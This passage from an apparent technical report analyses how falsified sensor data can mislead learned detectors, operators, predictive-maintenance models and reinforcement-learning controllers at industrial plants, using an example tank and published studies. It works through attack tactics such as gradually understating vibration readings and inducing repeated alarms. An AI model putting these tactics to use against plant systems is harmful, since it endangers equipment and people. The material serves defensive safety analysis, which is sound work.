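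CISA recommends that plants have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if an AI system fails, with thresholds for when to do so. Plants should add the AI system's new failure states, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their safety and incident procedures. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills needed for manual control, so plants should practise the fallback.

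A fallback procedure needs more detail than "return to conventional automation". In the example tank, suppose the detector has switched the PLC to the calculated level because an intruder is falsifying the level sensor. If the detector then fails and the PLC returns to its original rule, it will use the false readings again. The procedure has to state which measurement the PLC will use and who checks it against the sight glass.

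The guidance is voluntary. It sets no response times and does not list which actions need approval, so a plant could follow it and still choose a veto period that is too long for its process.

### When people are too slow

Some processes leave no time for an operator to approve an action. A protection relay has to detect a short circuit and open a breaker in roughly a tenth of a second, which no operator could do. Operators can also respond too late to slower processes if the alarm is confusing or the control room is busy.

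Manzi and colleagues calculated how much a slow response matters for their electrolyser. The first temperature alarm came 312 seconds after the attacker closed the cooling valve, and the damage 1,123 seconds after the alarm. The attack succeeds if the damage comes before the operator disconnects the power:

chance of success = chance that time to damage < response time

They treated both times as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average.

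| Average response time | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.002 |
| 10 minutes | About 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | About 0.86 |

An operator might need much longer than two minutes to confirm and diagnose the problem, and the attacker might have blocked the shutdown command. By the same formula, an automatic stop within ten seconds would reduce the chance to about 0.0005. An automatic stop would therefore add little protection if the operator normally responds within two minutes, but a great deal if the response takes half an hour. The smallest figures depend heavily on the assumed spread, which Manzi and colleagues did not measure.

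The need for speed justifies automatic action, but a learned detector doesn't have to trigger it. The electrolyser already had a fixed rule that disconnected the power at 110 °C, and the simulated temperature passed that limit about 11 minutes before the damage. The attack could succeed only because the attacker had disabled the rule. Moving the rule to equipment the attacker can't reach would solve the problem more directly than adding a learned detector, which the attacker might also disable. A fixed limit is also easier to test. A learned detector is easier to justify where no single limit marks the danger, or where a fixed limit would act too late.

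Even then, the model's authority can be limited. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated responses in security operations centres, would allow an action only if it is bounded, interruptible, recoverable and possible to reconstruct from evidence. Recovery in an office network may only require restoring a setting, but in a plant the process has to recover too.

On the example tank, the detector might be allowed to close the inlet for at most ten minutes, with a button that lets the operator reopen it sooner and a log that the detector can't alter. If the pump is running, the water level falls 222 mm in that time and takes 40 minutes to recover after the inlet reopens. A ten-minute closure therefore delays an overflow by 50 minutes, which gives people time to check the sight glass. If the pump has stopped, the delay is only ten minutes.

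The time limit alone would not protect the tank from induced alarms. Suppose an intruder triggers a closure every half hour, starting when the level is 500 mm. The tank loses 222 mm during each closure and regains only 111 mm before the next, so it runs dry after about 98 minutes, during the fourth closure. Limiting closures to one every 50 minutes would let the tank refill to 500 mm each time, and the level would never fall below 278 mm. Any alarm in between should go to the operator without moving the valve.

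## How do operators' responses to learned alarms lead to losses?

An alarm that goes to the operator instead of the valve protects the tank only if the operator interprets it correctly. As a controller, the operator already has a process model of the plant. A learned detector adds a second model, of the detector itself, which includes the operator's beliefs about whether it is running, which sensors it uses, what problems it can recognise and how often its alarms are false. These beliefs affect what the operator concludes from an alarm or the absence of one.

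### Four mistakes at the example tank

The table shows how a wrong belief about the detector can lead to an unsafe control action. It assumes that the float switch fails.

| Event | Operator's mistaken belief | Operator's unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm during an attack | The detector would have caught a false reading | Does not close the inlet when the level is above 800 mm [H-1] |
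| True alarm after many false ones | This one is false too | Does not close the inlet when the level is above 800 mm [H-1] |
| False alarm | The tank is about to overflow | Closes the inlet at 700 mm and keeps it closed for more than 31.5 minutes [H-2] |
| Alarm with no explanation | The fault is probably in a flow meter | Closes the inlet only after the level has passed 1,100 mm [H-1] |

In the first case, an intruder freezes the level reading at 700 mm during a fill, and the detector, with its 10 mm threshold, misses it. An operator watching the trend might notice within ten minutes that the reading hasn't moved, though it should have risen by 56 mm, but may not look if they have left that job to the detector. This over-reliance can make a tank with a working detector less safe than one without.

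The second mistake is disbelieving a true alarm. For example, an intruder fakes a steady reading of 450 mm and the detector raises an alarm, but the operator clears it out of habit. Disbelief leads to the same unsafe control action as over-reliance, but it needs a different remedy because the operator trusts the detector too little.

The third mistake could start with a wave that raises one reading by 12 mm. The operator closes the inlet as a precaution, then takes a phone call and forgets to reopen it.

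In the fourth case, the operator believes the alarm but doesn't know where to look. Suppose the fault could be in the level sensor, the inlet valve, the pump or either of two flow meters, and each takes 15 minutes to check. An operator who checks the level sensor last finishes after 75 minutes, but the tank overflows after 72. If a display showed that the level reading was 250 mm below the expected level, the operator would check the sight glass first and finish that check with 57 minutes to spare.

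Long before learned alarms, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had alarms and warning indications but did not understand that the reactor was losing coolant (Hall, Joe and Miyake, 2023), and part of the core melted.

### One real alarm in 527

At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the tank's detector raises about 526 false alarms a year, as the previous section calculated. Suppose there is also one real attack a year, and the detector catches it with one alarm:

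share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (526 + 1) = 1 in 527

If the detector catches half of attacks, the share falls to about 1 in 1,053. That may be closer to what a plant would experience. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors at the same 0.1 per cent rate. On a simulated chemical process, the classical methods had a detection rate of 1.00 for six of seven disturbances. Detection rates were lower on data from a real sodium test facility, by amounts that varied between detectors and disturbances.

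Ignoring every alarm is a bad policy, even though 526 out of 527 are false. The chance that the attack begins in any given minute is 1 in 525,600, but it is about a thousand times higher, 1 in 527, when there is an alarm. Checking all 527 alarms at 15 minutes each takes about 132 hours a year. That is worthwhile if a flood would cost more than paying someone for those hours, which it usually would.

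By the same calculation, a plant with a hundred such sensors would have about 144 false alarms a day, which would take 36 hours of work to check.

An independent reading can separate many of the false alarms from real attacks. Suppose a second sensor measuring the same level disagrees with the first in every real attack but in only 1 per cent of false alarms. If the operator hears an alarm only when the sensors disagree, about five false alarms a year remain alongside the real one, so roughly one alarm in six is real.

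### What alarms and explanations do to people

No published control-room experiment appears to test how operators respond to a learned detector during an attack, so the evidence on whether operators disbelieve alarms comes from other settings. In interviews reported by *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), five industrial participants complained about false positives from a commercial monitoring tool. Three of them received its warnings by email and had begun to ignore them.

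*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a learned system that monitors electricity production. The main difficulty had been the volume of alarms, and experts said that a daily report ranking the most serious deviations made it easier to decide what to investigate. This account comes from the system's own developers. A daily report also suits slow equipment faults much better than an attack that floods a tank in 72 minutes.

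In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on alarm load in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, to run the plant, and analysed data from 87. One group had ordinary alarms, a second had prioritised alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had all of these plus AI decision support. Each participant handled two simpler tank faults and a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms.

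During the alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm less often than the group without them (p = 0.034). This result is encouraging but not strong, because it was one of 31 tests for this comparison, and about one or two p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. Prioritising alarms doesn't require machine learning.

The AI support warned of faults early, explained their consequences and listed shortened recovery steps. Participants with this support reacted and recovered faster than the third group on the two simpler faults, but their error rate in the alarm flood was not significantly different (p = 0.176). With only 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to count on AI support when the control room is busiest. None of the faults involved a false reading, so the experiment measured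 the effect of alarm load, not deception.

Explanations can address the fourth mistake at the tank, but they may encourage the first. The review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that operators sometimes switch off advanced controllers they don't understand or trust, and that explanations shortened decision times and increased trust. More trust helps only when the advice is right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies linking greater over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations.

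*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a design in which a language model explains alarms but has no part in deciding whether to raise them, so a bad explanation cannot suppress an alarm. The operator could still read a fluent account of a "leak" that exists only in falsified data. The paper claims that the design benefits operator trust but does not measure this.

### Operators facing false readings

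Three studies showed people falsified plant readings, but none used a learned detector. The most detailed is *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems*, by Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, submitted in 2025 and published in March 2026. It combined real operators and equipment with STPA-Sec/S, a version of STPA-Sec that adds simulations to measure the effects of unsafe control actions.

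The researchers studied a small plant in Ancona, Italy, that uses water and air to imitate gas extraction. Conventional controllers adjust its valves. The researchers identified 90 unsafe control actions, kept the 65 that the plant's operators considered realistic, and tested three of them in two simulated attacks. In one attack, a false low level reading made the controller close the tank's water outlet, so the water rose. In the other, a false low pressure reading made it close the air outlet.

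Eight engineers took part, three with more than a year's experience at the plant and five with less. The experienced operators detected the false level after 262 seconds on average, and the novices after 434. For the false pressure, the averages were 238 seconds for the experienced operators and 289 for the novices. Both groups took about the same time to restore the plant. In the pressure attack, water output clearly dropped when novices took longer than about 350 seconds to detect the problem.

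The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹²⁰, greatly overstate the evidence. They come from 500 simulated runs per group, drawn repeatedly from recordings of the same eight people. Even if every experienced operator had outperformed every novice, a two-sided rank test on those eight people could not have given a p-value below 0.036. The researchers also inferred the operators' actions from where they stood, and they describe the work mainly as a demonstration of the method.

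The experienced operators often succeeded by combining information from sources that the operator's panel didn't display. Simone and colleagues suggest adding this information to the panel, which would help novices. But if it reaches the panel through the same controller as the false reading, an intruder in that controller could falsify it too.

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at Norway's Halden laboratory in which an attack on a simulated nuclear plant's turbine pressure control froze the pressure readings. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and so realised that something was wrong, but didn't suspect an attack. After learning that there might be one, the operator began to doubt other information as well. A warning that reads only "possible cyberattack" could therefore lead an operator to reject true readings.

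In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), two licensed operators handled simulated coolant leaks, some with displays that falsely showed normal conditions. The core stayed cooled in every run. However, Adams reports in the accompanying slides that plant automation sometimes acted before the operators did, so the result doesn't show whether they could have kept the core cooled on their own. One crew is also too few to establish whether false displays make operators less effective.

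The two operators said their job is to follow procedures first and diagnose the problem once the plant is stable. This habit kept them from spending too long on an unexplained alarm. It could fail if false readings led them to the wrong procedure, a possibility Adams proposes to study next. Lee, Lee and Seong (2021) consider existing nuclear emergency procedures insufficient for deliberate disruption.

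### Blocking an automatic action

An operator who supervises automation can also cause harm by stopping it. Shin and Kim (2026), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, applied STPA to a reactor whose emergency core cooling starts automatically eight hours after a trip. The operator can block the automatic start during those eight hours and can later release the block. They list four unsafe control actions:

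- The operator does not block the cooling when the reactor does not need it.
- The operator blocks the cooling when the reactor needs it.
- The operator does not release the block when the reactor needs cooling.
- The operator releases the block when the reactor does not need cooling.

Cooling the core when it isn't needed discharges coolant and can keep the plant shut for a long time, while failing to cool it when needed can damage it. To decide correctly, the operator may need to know the plant's condition, the time elapsed, the state of the cooling system, any maintenance under way and the criteria for blocking. Shin and Kim also include pressure from a disciplinary authority as a possible influence on the decision.

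The study involves no attack or machine learning, but the timer has the same structure as a detector that acts unless the operator vetoes it. An intruder could cause the second action by falsifying the coolant readings so that the block looks justified. The list covers only actions given or not given, so an analyst should add the case where the operator releases the block too late.

Another study from the same institute, by Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), analysed how several teams would bring a portable generator to a nuclear site that had lost power. Standard STPA gave 38 unsafe control actions, and in most of them a team omitted a required action or took it too late. A simplified version gave 25, partly because it combined those two types. It also dropped the type in which giving a command causes the hazard. Dropping it may suit an emergency in which the main danger is inaction, but the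 analysis would then have no category for an operator who acts on a false alarm.

### When is a human in the loop a safeguard?

CISA's advice to keep a person in the loop works only if that person can learn the true state of the plant and act in time. Suppose the operator needs 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, walk to the sight glass and close the inlet by hand. When the intruder reports 450 mm, the tank takes 72 minutes to overflow, so the operator has time to prevent it. If the pump has also stopped, the water rises from 700 to 1,100 mm in 14.4 minutes, and the operator is too late to prevent the overflow.

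Checking the control screen would take the operator only a few seconds, but the screen shows the intruder's false reading of 450 mm, just as the screens at Natanz showed readings that Stuxnet had recorded. Requiring the operator to approve the detector's recommendation adds delay but no new evidence if the operator and the detector both rely on that reading.

Some checks can make an attack worse. *Safety Graph* (2026) examined a chemical-plant test bench and found that connecting a workstation to the network to inspect a PLC exposed the workstation to the attacker.

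These cases lead to the following constraints:

- The display shall show which sensors the detector covers, whether it is running and which known faults it cannot detect.
- Each alarm shall show the reported value, the expected value and the first independent reading to check.
- The operator shall be able to check an independent level reading, such as the sight glass, without connecting a computer.
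- Scheduled sight-glass checks shall continue when the detector is silent.
- Where the operator cannot check and act before the loss, an automatic safeguard shall not wait for approval.

Staffing limits how many alarms a plant can check. If one field operator is on duty at all times and can spend half of each shift on alarms, the plant can make 48 checks a day. A hundred detectors with the example tank's error rate would produce three times that many alarms. The plant would then need more staff, a false alarm rate of about 0.03 per cent, or an independent reading that removes most of the false alarms. Preferably, the person who walks to the sight glass should not be the only one who can operate the plant.

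Drills should include false readings with no alarm as well as false alarms on a healthy tank, so that operators practise both doubting and trusting the detector. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators' tools, records each person's decision before and after they use the AI system's explanation. A plant could score its drills the same way, by counting how often operators abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

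Unannounced drills also change what operators expect from an alarm. One realistic test attack a month would raise the share of alarms that deserve a full response from 1 in 527 to about 1 in 41. Operators might then mistake a real attack for a drill. The procedure should therefore require the same sight-glass check in both cases, and organisers should reveal a drill only after someone has done the check.

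## What can false condition data do to predictive maintenance?

If an intruder falsifies the example tank's level reading, the operator may have 72 minutes to discover it. A maintenance planner may have months to discover false vibration readings, but the attacker can use those months to introduce the error gradually.

Reactive maintenance repairs a machine after it fails, and preventive maintenance services it at fixed intervals. Predictive maintenance depends on an estimate of the machine's remaining useful life, which *SurvCF(t)* (2026) defines as how much longer it can run before it fails or needs maintenance.

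### From a vibration reading to a work order

A worn bearing shakes more, runs hotter and can make its motor draw more current. Sensors measure these signs, and software reduces the measurements to a few numbers, such as a vibration speed in millimetres per second. A model then uses the recent history of those numbers to estimate the bearing's remaining life.

To predict how long a machine will last, engineers can train an autoencoder on data from a healthy machine. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) cites studies in which the autoencoder's error rises fairly predictably as a bearing or gear wears under a constant load. Engineers extend that curve to the level at which similar machines failed to estimate the time left. They can instead train a network directly on records of machines that ran until they failed.

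*Analyzing Emerging Challenges for Data-Driven Predictive Aircraft Maintenance Using Agent-Based Modeling* (Lee, Mitici and colleagues, 2023) describes how an airline turns the estimate into maintenance work. A data team produces the estimate and a second team checks it. If a brake is estimated to have 50 flights left and its planned replacement is further away than that, the second team asks for an earlier one. Planners then find a time when the aircraft, mechanics and parts are all available. Other systems leave out some of these people. *A Survey on Predictive Maintenance for Industry 4.0* (2020) describes systems in which software updates the schedule as new estimates arrive, and a few that also order the spare parts.

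In STPA terms, predictive maintenance is a slow control loop. A model uses sensor data to estimate the machine's remaining life, and the planner uses that estimate to instruct a technician, who works on the machine. The estimate makes up most of the planner's process model. The technician also provides feedback, because someone who opens a pump can see whether the bearing is worn.

Suppose the example tank has a second, standby pump, so H-3 (no water reaches the downstream process when it needs some) can occur only when both pumps are unavailable. The planner can schedule work on a pump, defer it, or remove the pump from service.

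| Control action | Unsafe control action | False data that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | The planner defers the repair when the running pump is close to failure and the standby is unavailable [H-3] | Vibration readings that are too low |
| Schedule | The planner schedules the repair for after the running pump will fail, when the standby is unavailable [H-3] | Readings that rise too slowly |
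| Remove from service | The planner removes the healthy pump from service when the other is close to failure [H-3] | High readings for the healthy pump and low ones for the worn pump |

### An 18-week delay

Suppose one pump's vibration rises by 0.1 mm/s a week and maintenance is due at 7.1 mm/s. At 5.1 mm/s, the pump has 20 weeks left. If an intruder makes every reading 20 per cent too low, the reported value reaches 7.1 mm/s only when the true value is 7.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.9 mm/s:

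delay = (8.875 − 7.1) ÷ 0.1 = 17.75 weeks

The work order therefore comes about 18 weeks late. The pump may survive the delay, since 7.1 mm/s is a maintenance limit and not the point of failure, but it runs with less margin than planned.

A sudden 20 per cent drop would look odd because it would appear to undo about ten weeks of wear overnight. The intruder can avoid this by understating the readings by 1 per cent in the first week, 2 per cent in the second and so on up to 20 per cent. The reported vibration still rises every week and reaches about 5.7 mm/s when the true value reaches 7.1 mm/s. The final delay is the same 18 weeks.

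The planner also lacks a warning that the tank's operator would have. A false water level soon causes a flood or an empty tank, but a worn pump can deliver the normal flow until shortly before it fails.

### Taking healthy machines out of service

If the intruder overstates the readings by 20 per cent instead, the reported value reaches 7.1 mm/s when the true value is 5.9, and the work order comes about 12 weeks early. A plant with one pump has to stop for an unnecessary repair. A plant with two pumps can keep running during the repair, but it has no standby until the technician finishes.

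The intruder can exploit that by overstating the healthy pump's vibration and understating the worn pump's. The planner then sends the healthy pump for repair and relies on the worn one. The false readings don't have to stop either pump directly, because the plant takes the healthy one out of service under its own maintenance procedure.

Opening a healthy machine can also damage it, for example if a technician misaligns the shaft or lets dirt into a bearing. A run of false work orders would add to schedule pressure, which can expose weak coordination between departments. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (2023) found that perceived schedule pressure had this effect in an incident where a person unintentionally started a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generator.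 They do not describe an attack.

### Experiments on NASA's turbofan data

Most experiments on how false data affects estimates of remaining life use C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. Each engine has 21 sensors, and models estimate how many operating cycles it has left.

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) assumed an attacker with a device on the aircraft's data bus who could alter the readings of three sensors. The attacker knew the sensors' normal limits and roughly when engines begin to degrade, but did not need the model's internal parameters. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) assumed an attacker who knew the model fully and used that knowledge to calculate the most damaging changes. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar,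 Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used one pattern of false values, calculated in advance, for every engine.

The table gives the main results. The errors are root-mean-square errors in cycles, a measure that gives large errors extra weight.

| Study | Size of the attack | Effect on the life estimate | Maintenance decision modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and colleagues | 3 of 21 sensors, changed by 0.01 to 0.05 per cent until the engine fails | Error rises from 5.36 to 43.8 in the least affected model and from 7.50 to 139.15 in the most affected | No |
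| Mode and Hoque | Readings changed by up to 0.3 on a normalised scale | Error rises by 194 to 451 per cent | No |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | One limited pattern added to each 30-cycle window | Estimate shifts by 65.3 cycles on average | Yes: 70 per cent of healthy windows lead to needless maintenance |

The importance of a 0.05 per cent change depends on how much the sensor's readings normally vary. If a temperature changes by only 0.5 per cent between a new engine and a failed one, the false reading is off by a tenth of that range. Ordinary calibration errors might also cause a model this sensitive to give bad estimates, so the result is partly a warning about the model itself.

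In one engine that Mode and colleagues examined, the estimated remaining life jumped to around 200 cycles while the true figure was falling towards 100 and below. They infer that engineers would postpone maintenance. They also note that the most affected model's estimates rose so far that engineers would probably suspect a fault. A shorter, 20-cycle attack distorted that engine's estimate for more than 45 cycles because the model kept using the false readings as part of its recent history.

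An attacker may not need the exact model. When Mode and Hoque calculated false readings for one type of neural network and fed them to another type, the second network's error rose from 5.77 to as much as 24.12 cycles. Their attacks raised some estimates of remaining life and lowered others, and they say an attacker might aim to delay maintenance or cause unnecessary maintenance. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 in a reading would be nearly a third of the sensor's range, which would be hard to call stealthy.

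Arunkumar and colleagues went further and fed the estimates into a rule that chooses immediate maintenance, inspection or no action. The rule puts a range of about 28 cycles on either side of each estimate. As printed, it orders immediate maintenance only if the upper end of the range is below 25 cycles, which would require an estimate below −3. An average shift of 65.3 cycles could not push the estimates for most healthy engines that low. The results make more sense if the experiments used the lower end of the range. That more cautious rule would help prevent missed repairs but make it easier for false data to trigger needless ones.

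In their model, an attacker could typically lower an estimate by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8, so causing needless maintenance was much easier than hiding a failing engine. The 2019 results show that this doesn't hold for every model and attack.

The researchers also replaced the planner with a language model. Given the same false readings, it made a harmful choice in 54 per cent of the cases where harm was possible. Some of its other answers were requests for an inspection, which happened to be safe. When the researchers added a check that made the model follow the decision rule, harmful choices rose to 88 per cent, because the rule relied on the same false estimate.

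The data came from finished simulations, so no engine failed because of these attacks. The dollar costs in *ConfGuard*, including $50,000 for a missed failure and $200 for a needless repair, are assumptions.

### The Idaho maintenance analysis

The false-data experiments cover the sensor and the model. Joe and colleagues examined the people further along the loop by applying STPA to a generic preventive maintenance system for nuclear plants. They did not analyze security, and the system did not include a learned life estimate.

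The analysis lists ten losses, seven hazards, 25 "ineffective control actions" and 27 design requirements. The actions are called "ineffective" because the analysis first covers commands that cause confusion or inefficiency, and leaves a fuller search for unsafe ones until later. The controllers are managers and supervisors, who authorise work, allocate people and money, set schedules and priorities, and enforce standards.

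Before listing any actions, the analysts found that the control structure had no formal communication link between the plant's own maintenance workers and its contractors, or between the two groups' first-line supervisors. A contractor who opened a pump and found a perfect bearing might therefore have no direct way to tell the plant's technicians that the work order looked wrong.

One ineffective action, in which a supervisor does not authorise maintenance before a component fails, resembles the deferred repair on the example tank. The corresponding requirement is that the information system must notify supervisors once it detects deterioration. An intruder who understates the vibration can defeat that requirement without touching the notification software, because the system never detects the deterioration. A security version of the requirement would also call for a warning when condition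 data are missing or when independent inspection results contradict them.

The published list has no row for authorising work on a machine that doesn't need it. It also marks the "stopped too soon, applied too long" type as not applicable throughout, because instructions are usually single messages. But removing a machine from service has a duration, and keeping a standby pump in the workshop too long leaves the plant without a backup. An analyst who adds false condition data to this analysis should add both unneeded work and overlong removal from service.

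### Using the weeks

An attacker has to falsify a trend slowly to hide it, but this gives the plant time for checks that would be too slow for a water level. In the gradual attack on the pump, the reported vibration rises by only about 0.045 mm/s a week over the first four weeks. A model that extends this trend raises its estimate of remaining life from 20 weeks to about 40, when the true figure has fallen to 16. A machine's remaining life doesn't increase unless someone repairs it or reduces its load, so an unexplained rise in the estimate should prompt an inspection.

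Arunkumar and colleagues built a similar check into their system. It compares each estimate with the engine's earlier ones and refers implausible changes to a person. The check cut needless maintenance from 70 per cent of healthy windows to 0.6 per cent under the fixed pattern of false values. But an idealised attacker who moved the estimate in small steps still succeeded in 64 per cent of healthy windows, because the check compared each new estimate with false ones it had already accepted.

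Updating that history only at inspections helped if the inspections were frequent enough. The attacker's success rate fell to 48 per cent with an inspection every 25 cycles. With one every 50 cycles, it was 66 per cent, slightly higher than without inspections, because the last trusted estimate was too old. An attacker who only wanted disruption could also send 96 per cent of decisions to a person, which would soon use up the staff available for inspections.

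The plant can often wait before deciding what caused a strange reading. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated this choice under 144 sets of assumed costs. Waiting six hours was cheapest in 113 of them, but the simulation assigned no cost to the wait itself. Deciding at once became better if an attack in progress did more than about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of its full damage every hour. If the damage were spread evenly over the pump's 18-week delay, it would be about 0.03 per cent an hour, so waiting six hours for a proper inspection would add little damage. If the pump is already close to failure, the damage may come all at once and the planner should not wait.

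For the example pump, a technician could measure the vibration with a handheld meter and give the result to the planner on paper. Suppose this reading and the reported one normally agree within 5 per cent. If the technician checks every four weeks, the second check after the gradual attack begins shows an 8 per cent difference, 12 weeks before the repair is due. With checks every 13 weeks, the first one shows a discrepancy seven weeks before the repair is due. With checks every 26 weeks, the first one comes six weeks after the repair was due.

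An intruder who knows about the checks can keep the understatement at 5 per cent, which delays the order by less than four weeks. The planner can allow for this by ordering the repair at a reported 6.7 mm/s instead of 7.1. When the readings are accurate, that brings the repair forward by four weeks.

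## Do rule-based limits protect a reinforcement-learning controller?

A learned controller turns each sensor reading into a command almost at once, whereas a maintenance planner can spend weeks checking a suspicious vibration reading. A safeguard for the controller therefore has to act as fast as the controller does. The usual choice is a fixed rule that can block the command.

Many machine-learning controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which commands earn the highest score. The designer defines a state (the information the controller receives), a set of actions (what it can change) and a reward (a number that scores each result). Training, usually in a simulator, produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

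For the example tank, the state could be the reported level, the valve position and the time of day, and the action could be to open or close the inlet. Suppose the reward gives one point for each unit of money saved and subtracts 100 points for each overflow. A policy that saves one unit a day by keeping the tank very full, but floods the room once in 200 days, earns 200 points and loses 100 over that period. Its net score of 100 is higher than the zero scored by a policy that saves nothing and never floods.

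A bigger penalty would help, but the score would still be an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes between meeting a limit on average and meeting it at every time step. Process plants typically need limits to be met at every time step. Standard algorithms don't guarantee this, and the versions that include limits mostly address meeting them on average.

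### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials has used a reinforcement-learning controller at a chemical plant in Japan since 2022, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. The controller sets two valves to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company, the controller's supplier, introduced it with the plant's staff. They first trained it on a simulator. Operators then typed its proposed valve settings into the plant's control system themselves, so they could reject a bad one. The controller operated the valves directly only after that, for 35 days in January and February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown it ran for most of another year, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS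 Materials had formally adopted it. The companies report no problems and 40 per cent lower steam use than under manual control.

The controller sets only two valves, using a model that works within 5 per cent of the target level. Staff can stop it and return to the ordinary control system, and the plant has separate safety instrumentation. During the 35 days, though, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't expected. An operator who has to ask permission may stop the controller too late, so operators need to know before the first day that they can override it.

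These are the companies' own accounts, and neither gives the number of overrides or mentions a test with false readings. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model stayed in use after maintenance, but the later account says a new version started in April 2022. They may mean different shutdowns, but the difference matters to anyone judging how well the model works after the plant changes.

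In nuclear power, reinforcement learning is still being tested on simulators, as the Korean reactor-startup network was. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained controllers to position the rotating drums that regulate a small reactor. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning followed changes in reactor conditions better than a fixed-setting version of PID, the standard feedback formula.

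### A rule between the controller and the valve

A rule layer checks each action the controller proposes against a permitted set. It lets permitted actions through and replaces any other with the nearest permitted action or a safe default. *SAVER* (2021) does this for a controller that regulates grid voltage by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The layer uses information about the grid to work out which adjustments keep the voltages in range, and moves the controller's proposal into that set.

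Suppose the example tank's learned controller proposes "open" or "close" every minute, and a rule layer in the PLC decides which command reaches the inlet valve. The rule layer changes "open" to "close" when the reported level is too high, and "close" to "open" when it is too low. The operator can switch off the learned controller, which returns the tank to the old 500 and 800 mm limits.

In the control structure, the rule layer is a separate controller between the learned controller and the valve. Each controller needs its own list of unsafe control actions. The table assumes that the float switch fails and, for the learned controller, that the rule layer doesn't intervene.

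| Type | Learned controller | Rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not propose opening the inlet when the tank is almost empty [H-2] | Does not replace "open" when the tank is almost full [H-1] |
| Given | Proposes opening the inlet when the tank is almost full [H-1] | Replaces "open" with "close" when the tank is almost empty [H-2] |
| Mistimed | Proposes opening the inlet more than 22 minutes after the level falls past 500 mm [H-2] | Replaces "open" more than a minute after the level passes 1,073 mm with the draw stopped [H-1] |
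| Wrong duration | Keeps proposing an open inlet for more than 108 minutes from 500 mm [H-1] | Keeps the inlet closed for more than 36 minutes from 800 mm [H-2] |

The rule layer's "given" and "wrong duration" rows describe losses the layer can cause even when the learned controller is right. A layer that only closed the inlet would protect against a flood but could leave the downstream process without water.

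### What the rule guarantees

The layer can guarantee that the tank won't overflow, whatever the learned controller proposes, if three premises hold:

- The plant model is correct. Here, the layer has to allow for the fastest possible rise, which is 27.8 mm a minute with the inlet open and no draw.
- The true level is within a known error, e, of the reported level.
- The layer has enough time to act, and the valve obeys.

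The highest safe limit is then

limit = overflow level − e − (fastest rise × reaction time)

Suppose e is 50 mm and the valve closes instantly, so the longest reaction time is the one-minute wait for the next reading. The limit is

1,100 − 50 − 27.8 = 1,022.2 mm

The layer must therefore close the inlet at a reported level no higher than 1,022 mm. If the inlet stays open at a reading of 1,021 mm, the true level could be 1,071 mm and reach 1,099 mm a minute later, just below the rim. To act before the float switch at 1,000 mm, the layer would need a limit of 922 mm. By the same reasoning, the limit for opening the inlet must be a reported level of at least 73 mm to keep the tank from running dry.

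A small change in the plant can invalidate the calculation. If higher supply pressure raises the inflow to 3.0 m³/h, the water can rise by 33.3 mm a minute and the overflow limit drops to 1,016 mm. If the inflow stays at its original value but the valve takes a minute longer to close, the limit drops to 994 mm. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the neural network, which is the main attraction of the design.

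### When the controller and the rule share a false reading

Suppose an intruder makes the level reading 100 mm too low. When the water reaches 1,100 mm, both the learned controller and the rule layer receive a reading of 1,000 mm. If the controller proposes keeping the inlet open, the rule layer allows it because the reading is below its 1,022 mm limit. The layer's logic is correct, but its process model has the same error as the controller's. At Natanz, one recording similarly misled both the operator and the protection program.

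The guarantee no longer holds once the hidden error can exceed e. With the detector that allows 5 mm on every reading, an intruder reaches an error of 50 mm in ten minutes. The lower limit of 922 mm allows an error of 150 mm before an overflow becomes possible, but the intruder reaches that in half an hour.

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, ask when a safety margin chosen for ordinary disturbances also covers an attack. They compare the largest estimation error in normal operation with the largest error an attacker can cause without triggering the alarm. If the error under attack is no larger, they call the system attack-robust. Their test depends on the plant, the estimator and the alarm threshold, but not on the attacker's method, so an engineer can run it before the plant starts.

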